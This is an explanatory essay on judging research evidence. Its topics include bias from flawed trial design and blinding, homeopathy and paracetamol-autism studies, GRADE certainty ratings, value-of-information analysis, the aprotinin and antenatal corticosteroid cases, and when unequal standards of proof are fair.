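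| Possible flaw | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The order of assignment may not have been random | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Staff may have known the next patient's assignment before enrolling them (poor concealment) | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Patients, staff or assessors may have known who received the treatment (lack of blinding) | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.93 |

If 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome and the treatment does nothing, a ratio of 0.87 would make the treatment appear to cut that to about 18%. That ratio is equivalent to a d of about 0.08. A bias of that size hardly matters if the true effect is 0.5, but it is larger than the average effect in the school trials. Study quality therefore matters most where people are arguing about small effects.

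We can't correct a particular result by subtracting the average bias. For poor randomisation, the estimated spread between topics implies ratios from about 0.75 to 1.11, so in some topics the weaker trials would understate the benefit. The flaws also tend to occur together. After Savović and colleagues adjusted for the other flaws, the ratio for poor randomisation was 0.95, with an interval that included 1 (no bias).

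The judgements of study quality are crude. Reviewers rated only 3% of trials as at high risk of bias from how the random order was generated, but 50% as "unclear". The comparison is therefore mostly between trials whose reports describe their methods and those whose reports do not. Some of the second group may have been well run, which would make the effect of real flaws look smaller than it is.

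### Why the findings on blinding disagree

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, expected to confirm that blinding matters. They studied 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials and checked separately whether patients, staff and assessors knew who had received the treatment, writing to some of the trials' authors when reports were unclear. They found that blinding any of these groups had no clear average effect on the estimated treatment effects.

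Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, combined 41 studies of this kind. For poor concealment they found a ratio of 0.92, the same as Savović and colleagues. For blinding they found far larger effects than Moustgaard and colleagues:

| Who was not blinded | Moustgaard and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
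|---|---|---|
| Patients reporting their own outcomes | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) |
| Assessors judging subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The intervals for patients do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two figures. A better explanation is that they come from different kinds of comparison.

Most studies of blinding compare one trial with another. A few trials have instead randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the same trial, or had blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients. A review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients this way found that lack of blinding exaggerated patients' reports of benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. This converts to a ratio of odds ratios of 0.36, the same figure that Wang and colleagues give, so their estimate is probably based on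 those trials.

Comparisons within a trial give stronger evidence of cause because the two groups differ only in blinding. But they are rare, and the large bias in those 12 trials appeared in complementary medicine, where patients who know they are receiving a treatment may strongly expect it to help. Nobody knows how far the figure applies to other treatments, such as blood pressure drugs.

Comparisons between trials cover many more treatments but are easier to confound. An unblinded trial may recruit a wider range of patients and supervise them less closely, which would reduce the measured benefit and hide any exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. Patients in a blinded trial may also guess their treatment from its side effects, which makes blinded and unblinded trials more alike in practice.

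In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) analysed comparisons within trials and between trials separately. For unblinded assessors judging yes-or-no outcomes, the comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). The comparisons between trials gave 0.82, but the one study that adjusted for concealment gave 1.04. Even the evidence from within trials is unsettled, since 0.86 is a much smaller bias than the 0.69 that Wang and colleagues found.

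*Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 meta-epidemiological studies, reports that poor concealment was significantly associated with larger effects in 11 of 18 analyses, and lack of double blinding in 5 of 15. This vote count doesn't show that concealment matters and blinding doesn't, because we would expect 5 significant results out of 15 if the bias from lack of blinding were real and the analyses had 33% power.

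Blinding probably matters a great deal when hopeful patients rate their own symptoms and much less when the outcome is death. Subjective results from unblinded trials warrant suspicion, but the evidence doesn't support reducing them all by a fixed amount.

### Homeopathy

Homeopathic remedies are often so dilute that they probably contain no molecules of the original substance. If they have no effect, trials of them show what results bias and chance can produce alone.

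In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy with 110 trials of conventional medicine, matched for the condition treated and the type of outcome. In both groups, smaller trials and those of lower quality showed larger benefits. When the researchers kept only the large trials of higher quality, the eight homeopathy trials gave an odds ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.19. The six conventional trials gave 0.58, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.85. The researchers concluded that the results were consistent with homeopathy being a placebo.

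An earlier meta-analysis, *Are the clinical effects of homoeopathy placebo effects* (1997), had found a large benefit across 89 trials and a smaller one in the 26 good-quality trials. Put on the same scale, with 1 meaning no effect, the estimates shrink steadily:

| Trials of homeopathy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| All 89 trials in the 1997 analysis | 0.41 |
| The 26 good-quality trials in the 1997 analysis | 0.60 |
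| The 21 higher-quality trials in the 2005 analysis | 0.76 |
| The 8 large trials among those 21 | 0.88 |
| Prediction for a trial as large as the largest, from all 110 trials | 0.96 |

Critics object to narrowing the 21 trials to eight. In *The conclusions on the effectiveness of homeopathy highly depend on the set* (2008), Lüdtke and Rutten pooled the 21 higher-quality trials and found a statistically significant benefit, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.59 to 0.99. As they gradually raised the minimum trial size, the odds ratio moved between 0.71 and 1.02, and most of the results were not significant. The result for the eight largest trials depended heavily on one trial of muscle soreness in 400 long-distance runners.

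Lüdtke worked for a foundation that funds research on homeopathy and Rutten is a homeopathic doctor, but their point is sound. A quality filter is another choice researchers can make after seeing the data, and tobacco companies have funded criticism of study quality for that reason. Lüdtke and Rutten claimed to have shown only that Shang and colleagues' conclusion was less definite than it looked, not that homeopathy works.

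The comparison with conventional medicine is also weaker than it seems. The final step compared eight trials with six, so the trials were no longer matched. Only the conventional result was statistically significant, but the ratio between the two results is about 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.5, which includes 1, or no difference.

The prediction of 0.96 partly answers the first objection, because it uses all 110 trials and doesn't depend on a cut-off. But it assumes that the relationship between trial size and effect continues to the largest trials, and its interval, from 0.73 to 1.25, includes a useful benefit. The results therefore fit well with homeopathy being a placebo, but they don't rule out an effect by themselves. Much of the confidence that homeopathy doesn't work comes from chemistry.

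### Paracetamol and autism

Researchers can't easily withhold paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) from pregnant women at random, so most evidence on whether it causes autism comes from observational studies. Women take it for fever, infection, migraine and other pain. These conditions, or genes that make them more likely, may be linked to autism whether or not the mother takes the drug.

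In 2021 Silvia Alemany and colleagues pooled data from six European cohorts with over 70,000 children. Children whose mothers had taken paracetamol in pregnancy had 19% higher odds of autistic symptoms. That figure is adjusted for many differences between the families, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

A sibling comparison deals with some of the rest. It compares children of the same mother when she took the drug in one pregnancy and not in another, so anything constant in the family cancels out. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) used both methods on nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden:

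| Comparison | Relative risk of autism with paracetamol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw risk by age 10 (1.53% against 1.33%) | 1.15 | |
| Adjusted for measured differences | 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.08 |
| Siblings | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.04 |

A difference between families would produce this pattern. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because sibling comparisons have their own weaknesses. They use only families in which the pregnancies differed, and something else, such as an infection, may have differed too. A mother whose first child is autistic may also behave differently in her next pregnancy.

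Poor records are probably the most serious problem. The Swedish records showed paracetamol use in only 7.5% of pregnancies, whereas surveys elsewhere often find that about half of pregnant women take it. If half of the Swedish women took it, about 46% of the children recorded as unexposed were actually exposed, and a true relative risk of 1.10 would appear as about 1.05. The problem is worse in sibling comparisons, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy is likely to take it in another. If three quarters of the siblings recorded as unexposed were actually exposed, a relative risk of 1.10 would appear as only 1.02.

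Both figures are within the Swedish intervals, so on these assumptions the study could have missed a 10% increase, which would be roughly one extra case of autism for every 750 children exposed. A 50% increase would have appeared as about 1.09 among siblings, well outside the interval. The study is good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a very small one.

Later reviews disagreed mainly about which designs to trust. In August 2025 Diddier Prada and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of paracetamol and developmental disorders, including autism and ADHD. Of these, 27 had found a positive association. The reviewers did not pool the results, but judged the evidence consistent with a link. The following month the US government announced a warning for the drug's label, although the Food and Drug Administration acknowledged that nobody had established that it causes autism.

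In January 2026 Francesco D'Antonio and colleagues gave priority to sibling comparisons and found an odds ratio for autism of 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.03. This is almost identical to the Swedish result because the Swedish study supplied most of the data, so it adds little independent confirmation and carries over any error in the Swedish records. Still, the sibling results seem the better guide, because 27 positive studies are weak evidence if they all compare different families and could share the same bias.

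### What "low certainty" means

Many medical reviewers summarise these considerations with a system called GRADE. It rates the certainty of evidence, meaning how likely an estimate is to be close to the truth, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, which Pitre and colleagues list:

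- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws that could have distorted their results.
- Inconsistency: their results differ more than reviewers can explain.
- Indirectness: the studies asked a somewhat different question, for example about other patients.
- Imprecision: the confidence interval is too wide.
- Publication bias: unfavourable results are probably missing.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when an effect is very large.

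A rating of "low certainty" means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, in either direction. Mah and Pitre's estimate that magnesium helps older people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner has low certainty, so the real benefit could be nothing or half an hour. Evidence that a treatment doesn't work would be a high-certainty estimate close to zero, so it is a mistake to read "low-certainty evidence" as "it doesn't work."

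GRADE recommends wording that shows how certain the evidence is. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces pain" when certainty is high, "probably reduces pain" when it is moderate, and "may reduce pain" when it is low. When certainty is very low, they write that the effect is unclear. "May" is therefore a technical term in a Cochrane summary, although few readers will know that.

The certainty rating also depends on the question. Pitre and colleagues decided in advance that a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 was the smallest bias that mattered. Their interval for unblinded assessors, 0.81 to 0.92, includes that value, so they lowered the certainty to moderate. If they had asked only whether any exaggeration exists, they would have had no reason to lower it for imprecision, because the whole interval is below 1.

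A low rating doesn't show why the evidence is poor. One small, careful trial and 30 large, biased ones can both be rated "low", so the reasons for a rating are often more informative than the rating.

### Studies that should not count

Checks on bias generally assume that the researchers carried out the study they describe. But researchers sometimes fabricate trials, and a fabricated trial can have an excellent description of its randomisation.

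Chang Xu and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted trials and recalculated 3,902 medical meta-analyses that had included at least one of them. Removing the retracted trials changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8%. Journals retract trials for various reasons, including honest error, so not all of these were fraudulent. But removing retracted trials still leaves in any fraudulent ones that nobody has detected.

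Mass-produced papers are a different problem, because their data can be genuine. The US government runs a large health survey called NHANES and makes the data freely available. Anyone can pick a disease and one possible cause, run a standard analysis and write up the association. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 such papers, with about four published a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They re-examined 28 associations with depression, and only 13 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

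Even those 13 might only reflect Meehl's crud factor. Several papers on the same association also don't count as several studies if they analyse the same people. If ten teams do this and each gets a standard error of 0.10, a reviewer who pools their results as independent will report a standard error of about 0.03. The correct figure is still about 0.10, because the teams collected no new data.

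## When is more research worth doing?

Even a paper that adds no new data can end by saying that more research is needed. Medical reviewers say so nearly every time. Vlassov (2004), in *Further research is needed*, found such a statement in 93 of 100 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews. Reviewers made it no less often when they had enough data to judge a treatment ineffective. (Vlassov went on to call for further research into why.)

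Larger counts show a similar pattern. Regina El Dib and colleagues reported in 2007 that 96% of about 1,000 Cochrane reviews recommended further research, and they later repeated the count with 1,128 reviews from 2011. Reviewers recommended more research 98% of the time when they found too little evidence of either benefit or harm, and 95.5% of the time when they judged the treatment likely to be beneficial. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so the recommendation hardly helps a reader tell one kind of review from the other. Among 207 reviews of physiotherapy, *Mapping of the evidence from systematic reviews of the Cochrane Collaboration* found only one that reported a benefit and did not recommend further studies.

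Reviewers can reasonably ask for more research on a treatment that seems to work. "Likely to be beneficial" is weaker than proven, and they may want to know about doses, side effects or other kinds of patient. But some reviewers ask for more research on questions that they have declared closed. Until 2019, Cochrane could label a review "stable" if it did not need regular updates. *Enough evidence and other endings* (Bastian and Hemkens, 2019) found that 39 of 7,645 reviews had this label because new studies were unlikely to change a firm conclusion. In more than half of the 39, the reviewers still wrote that the same question needed further research.

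The request for more research may have been right and the "conclusive" label wrong. *When is the evidence conclusive* (2022), by Babić and colleagues, examined 40 reviews that Cochrane had declared conclusive and found that 70% of the outcomes in their summary tables had low or very low certainty ratings.

Those ratings are a better guide than the request for research. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* compared 150 Cochrane reviews with later updates that included new data. The direction and statistical significance of the result stayed the same in 27 of 29 updates (93%) where certainty had been high, and in 65% to 76% where it had been lower. Results rated moderate were no more stable than those rated very low, so the useful distinction seems to be between "high" and every other rating.

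### Why people keep asking

In the 2012 blog post *Less research is needed*, Trish Greenhalgh, a London professor of primary care, blames hope and vested interests for calls for more research. Companies, policymakers, academics and patient groups often all have a stake in a large study. If it finds little, they can treat the result as a reason to invest more. One example is training people to manage their own chronic illnesses. After dozens of randomised trials, most patients still do not manage their illness effectively, and researchers conclude that the training needs more trials.

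Researchers probably also have a simpler incentive to call for more study. Doing so is easy and offends nobody, while declaring a question closed weakens the case for their next grant.

Greenhalgh proposes that when a paper concludes that more research is needed, funding for related studies should stop until researchers can justify continuing them. Several readers replied that trials with null results are useful because they show which treatments to drop. Another pointed out that many studies are badly flawed, so better research is needed. Greenhalgh also recalls a laboratory supervisor's advice to rethink the question, the study or its assumptions if ten readings had not produced a significant result. That advice may suit large effects in a laboratory, but ten readings would often fail to detect a modest real effect like streptokinase's.

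Some journals have banned the phrase "more research is needed", some as early as 1990, because it is true of almost any subject and therefore redundant. Their editors asked authors to specify what kind of research they wanted and what question it should answer.

### What information is worth

Carl Phillips suggested in 2001 that papers should assess the likely value of the research they call for. Economists do this with value-of-information analysis. It assumes that information is worth having only if it might change a decision, and measures its value by the losses a better decision would avoid.

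Suppose researchers estimate a treatment's net benefit, meaning the value of its health gains minus its extra costs, at £100 per patient. Their uncertainty about the true figure is a bell curve with a standard deviation of £200. Doctors should use the treatment on present evidence, but there is a 31% chance that its true net benefit is below zero. If it is, the average loss is £128 per patient. Someone who knew the true figure could avoid that loss, so perfect information is worth 31% of £128, or about £40 per patient. When the estimated benefit is positive, the general formula is:

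value of perfect information = SD × φ(mean / SD) − mean × Φ(−mean / SD)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area to the left of it.

Now suppose earlier studies have cut the standard deviation to £50. The chance of a net loss falls to 2.3%, and the average size of such a loss falls to £19. Perfect information is then worth about 42 pence per patient.

| Estimated net benefit | Standard deviation | Chance of a net loss | Value of perfect information per patient | Value for 100,000 patients |
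|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £200 | 31% | £40 | £4 million |
| £100 | £50 | 2.3% | 42p | £42,000 |
| £600 | £200 | 0.1% | 8p | £7,600 |

The uncertainty in the third row is as large as in the first, but almost every plausible value leads to the same decision. A question can therefore be settled for someone deciding whether to use a treatment even if the size of the effect is still uncertain.

No real study provides perfect information, so these figures are upper limits. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (2016) notes that the value must exceed the cost of the research for it to be worthwhile, but that this alone is not enough. To judge a particular study, analysts calculate the expected value of sample information, which *Value of Information* (2015) defines as the average gain in net benefit from conducting the study.

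In the first row, suppose that net benefit varies between individual patients with a standard deviation of £2,000. A trial with 200 people per group would then have a standard error of £200. The trial's expected value would be about £20 per patient, or £2 million for 100,000 patients. At £2,000 per participant, it would cost £800,000 and be well worth doing. A trial four times as large would be worth £3.2 million but would cost the same amount. The smaller trial is the better choice, even though the larger one would leave less uncertainty.

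The same 400-person trial would be practically worthless in the second row. To outweigh the existing evidence, it would have to show a net loss of more than £1,600 per patient, over eight standard errors below the expected result.

Delay also reduces the value of a trial. If the 100,000 patients need treatment at a steady rate over ten years and the trial takes four years, only 60,000 can benefit from its results. The 400-person trial in the first row is then worth £1.2 million instead of £2 million.

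The calculation is only as accurate as the standard deviation used in it. Suppose the earlier studies in the second row might share a bias, and the uncertainty about that bias has a standard deviation of £100. The total standard deviation is then √(50² + 100²), or about £112, and perfect information is worth about £11 per patient, or £1.1 million in total rather than £42,000. More studies with the same bias would provide little of that value, but a study without it might provide a lot.

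In the first row, doctors should normally use the treatment now, and someone should also run the trial. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001) stresses that these are separate decisions. The main exceptions are when adopting a treatment is expensive to reverse, or when patients who can already get it would refuse to join a trial.

Few reviewers do any of this. Bastian and Hemkens searched 2,415 plans for future Cochrane reviews and found none that mentioned value of information. A full analysis takes time and expertise, so *To RCT or not to RCT* (Petticrew, Chalabi and Jones, 2012) offers a flow chart to help policymakers judge whether a new public health trial would be informative enough to be worth running.

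### Aprotinin: more trials of the wrong question

The drug aprotinin reduces bleeding during and after surgery. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues analysed 64 controlled trials of it, published between 1987 and 2002. The pooled results of the first 12 trials were enough to establish the effect on bleeding by 1992. Researchers still ran another 52, and patients in the control groups had blood transfusions that the drug might have prevented.

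Many of those researchers seem not to have known what others had found. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, the share of relevant earlier trials that each new report cited fell from a high of 33% to 10% in the most recent reports. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median trial. None cited the systematic reviews published in 1994 and 1997.

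More research on aprotinin was still worth doing after 1992. Bleeding matters mainly because of what it leads to, and nobody had established whether patients who took the drug were more likely to survive. In *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, Rosén (2009) examined the 52 studies behind a 2007 Cochrane estimate of the drug's effect on deaths. Most had fewer than 100 patients. Only seven of the 51 randomised trials were designed to study deaths, and only 16 reported how long patients were followed. The remaining study, the largest, turned out not to be properly randomised.

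A trial needs about 1,900 people per group to have 80% power to detect a rise in deaths from 4% to 6%. The Cochrane reviewers pooled 7,721 patients and estimated that the risk of death was 10% lower with aprotinin than with a placebo, with an interval from 33% lower to 20% higher. Meanwhile, large observational studies were finding more deaths with aprotinin. In one, with 78,199 patients, the odds of death were 64% higher. Critics replied that surgeons preferred the drug for patients at high risk of bleeding, who may have been more likely to die anyway.

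The BART trial compared aprotinin with two other drugs that reduce bleeding in patients having high-risk heart surgery. *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery* reports that 6.0% of patients given aprotinin died within 30 days, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% of those given the alternatives. The relative risk of death with aprotinin, compared with the other two drugs combined, was 1.53 (confidence interval 1.06 to 2.22). The manufacturer took aprotinin off the market. Fergusson, who had shown how many earlier trials were redundant, was BART's lead author.

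David Henry, who led the Cochrane review, replied to Rosén that pooling small trials is a reasonable way to study outcomes that no single trial could. Henry's team updated the review and found more deaths with aprotinin than with the other drugs, but still no increase compared with a placebo. Both results could be true if the other drugs are safer than no treatment. Henry also acknowledged that small trials may not have reported some deaths, which could have hidden a real increase. Rosén seems right that the early trials couldn't settle whether aprotinin is safe, but that doesn't show that it is more dangerous than a placebo.

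The question has since reopened in Europe. *Half-Dose versus Full Dose of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery* describes how aprotinin returned to the European market in 2016, on condition that its new owner set up a registry of patients. A 2022 safety study based on the registry found no cause for concern. But everyone in the registry had taken aprotinin, so the study is weak evidence on whether they would have done better with another drug.

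In 1992, another small trial of aprotinin's effect on bleeding was worth almost nothing, because no plausible result would have changed what surgeons did, but a large trial that counted deaths could have been very valuable. Asking only whether "the evidence on aprotinin" was settled would have missed this difference.

### Antenatal corticosteroids: when a settled question reopens

Doctors give corticosteroids to women who are about to give birth too early because the drugs help the baby's lungs mature. *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of imminent preterm birth* dates the first randomised trial to 1972. Cochrane based its logo on an early meta-analysis of the treatment, as an example of evidence that doctors had been slow to act on. By 2017 the Cochrane review included 30 trials, and the risk of a newborn dying was about 31% lower with the drugs (interval 19% to 41%).

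Most of these trials took place in rich countries. In 2015 a large trial in six poorer countries tested a programme to increase the use of corticosteroids. Deaths among premature babies did not fall, and across the whole population there were more stillbirths, newborn deaths and infections in mothers. One suggested explanation is that the drugs raise the risk of infection, which is more dangerous where medical care is poor and mothers are malnourished.

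The World Health Organization (WHO) responded by recommending the drugs only where hospitals could date pregnancies accurately, rule out infection in the mother and provide adequate care for premature babies. It also made new trials a priority. This was sensible even though 30 trials already existed, because few had involved the patients in question, there was now a specific reason to fear harm, and doctors had to decide whether to treat very large numbers of women.

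*Antenatal dexamethasone for early preterm birth in low-resource countries* (2020) reports the main trial that followed, in 29 hospitals in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. An independent board stopped it early, after 2,852 women had joined, because the benefit was clear. Among babies whose mothers received dexamethasone, a corticosteroid, 19.6% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% in the placebo group. Treating about 25 women prevented one death. Infections were no more common in mothers who received the drug.

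Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, and the interval for the number of women treated to prevent one death was wide, from 14 to 110. The researchers had also chosen hospitals that could meet WHO's conditions and supplied them with ultrasound and breathing equipment. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the 2015 trial, and corticosteroids may still do harm where staff can't tell which women are about to give birth early. But the later trial did answer the question of whether the drugs work in adequately equipped hospitals in poorer countries. *Updated WHO recommendations on antenatal corticosteroids and tocolytic therapy* (Vogel, Ramson and colleagues, 2022) describes how WHO replaced its 2015 recommendations in light of the new evidence.

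Researchers then turned to narrower questions. Another WHO trial compares two doses with a placebo in women likely to give birth only a few weeks early, for whom it is less clear whether the benefits outweigh the risks. ISRCTN's *ACTION III* entry lists the trial as running from July 2020 to July 2026.

### What a call for research should state

A useful call for research should state who the study would include, what it would compare, how large it would have to be and which result would change a decision. The plan for the dexamethasone trial provided nearly all of this:

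- Population: women between 26 and 34 weeks pregnant who were likely to give birth within 48 hours, in hospitals that met WHO's conditions.
- Comparison: dexamethasone against an identical placebo.
- Size: 6,018 women, enough for 90% power to detect a fall in newborn deaths from 25% to 21.3%.
- Result: fewer deaths, without a rise of 25% or more in infections among mothers, would support using the drug in such hospitals.

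Most calls for more research are much vaguer. *How useful are Cochrane reviews in identifying research needs* (Clarke, Clarke and Clarke, 2007) examined 2,535 reviews. In 82%, the reviewers named a specific treatment to study, but only 30% specified the participants and 52% the outcomes. Just 17% specified all three. Clarke and colleagues still regard the reviews as a rich source of suggestions, which is fair for finding possible topics, but a funder needs to know more to choose between them.

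EPICOT+, a checklist for research recommendations, covers the existing evidence, population, intervention, comparison, outcome and date, plus extras such as the burden of disease. *An evaluation of the recommendations for primary nutrition research addressing noncommunicable disease* applied it to 150 Cochrane reviews of nutrition and found that the comparison was among the items reviewers most often left out. A call for more research on a diet is hard to act on if it doesn't specify whether to compare that diet with another or with no diet.

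The result that would change a decision is probably the hardest item to supply, and it is a good test of whether the study is worth doing. For the treatment with an estimated benefit of £100 and a standard deviation of £50, anyone proposing another 400-person trial would have to write that doctors should stop using the treatment if the trial finds a net loss of more than £1,600 per patient. Nobody expects such a result, so a funder would have good reason to spend the money on something else.

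## When is it fair to demand more proof of one claim than of another?

The amount and kind of evidence people require before accepting a claim or acting on it usually varies from claim to claim. A drug regulator normally wants randomised trials before accepting that a drug works, but may add a warning to its label after a few worrying case reports. Standards can reasonably differ because some claims are much less likely to be true in the first place, and some mistakes do much more harm than others. But people also demand more proof of conclusions they dislike, and this can be hard to distinguish from caution.

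### Surprising claims

Suppose a study has 80% power and uses the 5% significance level. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds of the claim by 16, whatever the claim is. The conclusion still depends on the starting point:

| Chance that the claim is true beforehand | After one significant study | After three |
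|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 64% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.4% |

Someone who accepts the first claim after one study and still doubts the last after three is giving every study exactly the same weight.

In the table, only chance can produce a false success. If there is also a 1% chance that a laboratory's method has a hidden flaw that always produces a positive result, no number of successes from that laboratory can multiply the odds by more than 100, so a one-in-a-million claim could never get above about one in 10,000. A sceptic is therefore right to ask for a different kind of study, designed to rule out the flaw, instead of more repeats of the same one.

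Anyone can protect an opinion by declaring the alternative wildly improbable. A low starting probability therefore needs reasons other than dislike of the claim, and other people must be able to examine them, such as how often similar claims have turned out to be true or how much well-tested science would have to be wrong for the claim to be true.

### Costly mistakes

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of the second reason in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, someone has to decide how much is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for much less evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan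 Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

For a simple choice between acting and not acting, we can calculate how sure we need to be. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of acting if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

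p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose officials suspect that a town's tap water is contaminated. Telling people to boil it for a few days would cost £50,000 if the water is clean and save £950,000 overall if it is contaminated, so the advice is worth giving if the probability of contamination is above 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 5%. Replacing the whole treatment works would waste £19 million if the water is clean and save £1 million overall if it is contaminated, so the probability would have to be above 19 / 20, or 95%.

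If the officials think there is a 30% chance of contamination, they should tell people to boil their water and leave the treatment works alone. These decisions are consistent because a drastic measure requires a higher probability of contamination than a minor precaution does. The officials' estimate is 30% in both cases, so they would be wrong to defend the boiling notice by announcing that the water is contaminated, and a resident would be equally wrong to conclude from the decision about the treatment works that the water is clean. An industry that wants near-certainty before it will accept a minor precaution is using a threshold that suits only a drastic measure.

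The two reasons for unequal standards can be combined. The evidence needed before acting is:

likelihood ratio needed = (C / B) / (odds that the claim is true beforehand)

If the officials had started with only a 1% suspicion, they would need evidence of about 5 to 1 before issuing the notice and about 1,900 to 1 before replacing the treatment works. It can therefore be fair to demand hundreds of times more evidence for one decision than for another.

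### Should scientists consider the costs?

Many scientists and philosophers want to keep values out of decisions about which hypotheses to accept. On this view, a scientist should work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave officials or voters to decide whether that is probable enough to act on. Readers can then all use the same report, even if the consequences of a mistake differ between them. A scientist who quietly raises the standard of proof for an alarming finding has made the readers' decision for them, perhaps without their noticing.

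Rudner replied that this doesn't remove the problem, because a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. His reply seems right, but it proves less than he wanted, because the scientist can report a range, and being wrong by a few percentage points usually matters much less than declaring dirty water clean.

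A better argument is that scientists often can't report just a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but concludes that scientists who advise on policy have to make value judgements for practical reasons. For example, medical reviewers who use GRADE must rate the certainty of evidence using categories such as "moderate" or "low". In borderline cases, they have to consider whether it would be worse to encourage a useless treatment or discourage a good one.

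Philosophers had tried to keep everything except reason and evidence out of the justification of hypotheses, an ideal that Douglas rejects in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Doing so need not let people believe whatever suits them. The harm a mistake would do can help decide how much evidence is enough, but it can't count as evidence. For example, the terrible harm that contamination would do is a reason to test water carefully, but it doesn't show that the water is contaminated.

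### Unwelcome conclusions

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one of their experiments. Participants believed they were testing themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People waited longer before accepting the result when it meant they had the deficiency.

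In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. If they liked the student, they kept turning over cards, hoping to find something good. If they disliked him, they stopped after a few cards, according to Decision Science News. Researchers do the same thing when they stop collecting data as soon as they get the result they wanted.

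Waiting longer for the strip to change may be rational. Someone who feels well has some reason to doubt a diagnosis, and it is worth checking whether an alarm about a dangerous condition is false. The uneven use of the cards is harder to excuse, because likeability is a poor guide to intelligence.

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

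On a scale from −8 to 8, students who supported the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence as 3.1 points better conducted than the study that didn't. Students who opposed the death penalty rated it 1.8 points worse. The studies' methods can't explain this, because each method was paired with the deterrence finding for some students and with the other finding for the rest.

The students seem to have used the details to dismiss findings they disliked. When opponents knew only that a study had found deterrence, they reported moving 0.4 points towards supporting the death penalty. After reading about its methods and critics' views of them, they reported moving 0.9 points away. Supporters did the reverse with the study that found no deterrence. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides said they were more convinced of their original views.

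Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar results, but they doubt that the two sides really moved apart. Lord and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on students to estimate how much their own opinions had changed. Several later replications measured attitudes before and after the experiment, and none found that people became more extreme. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

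Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people do sometimes become more extreme, but infrequently. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers gave people arguments against the political positions that mattered most to them, and found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

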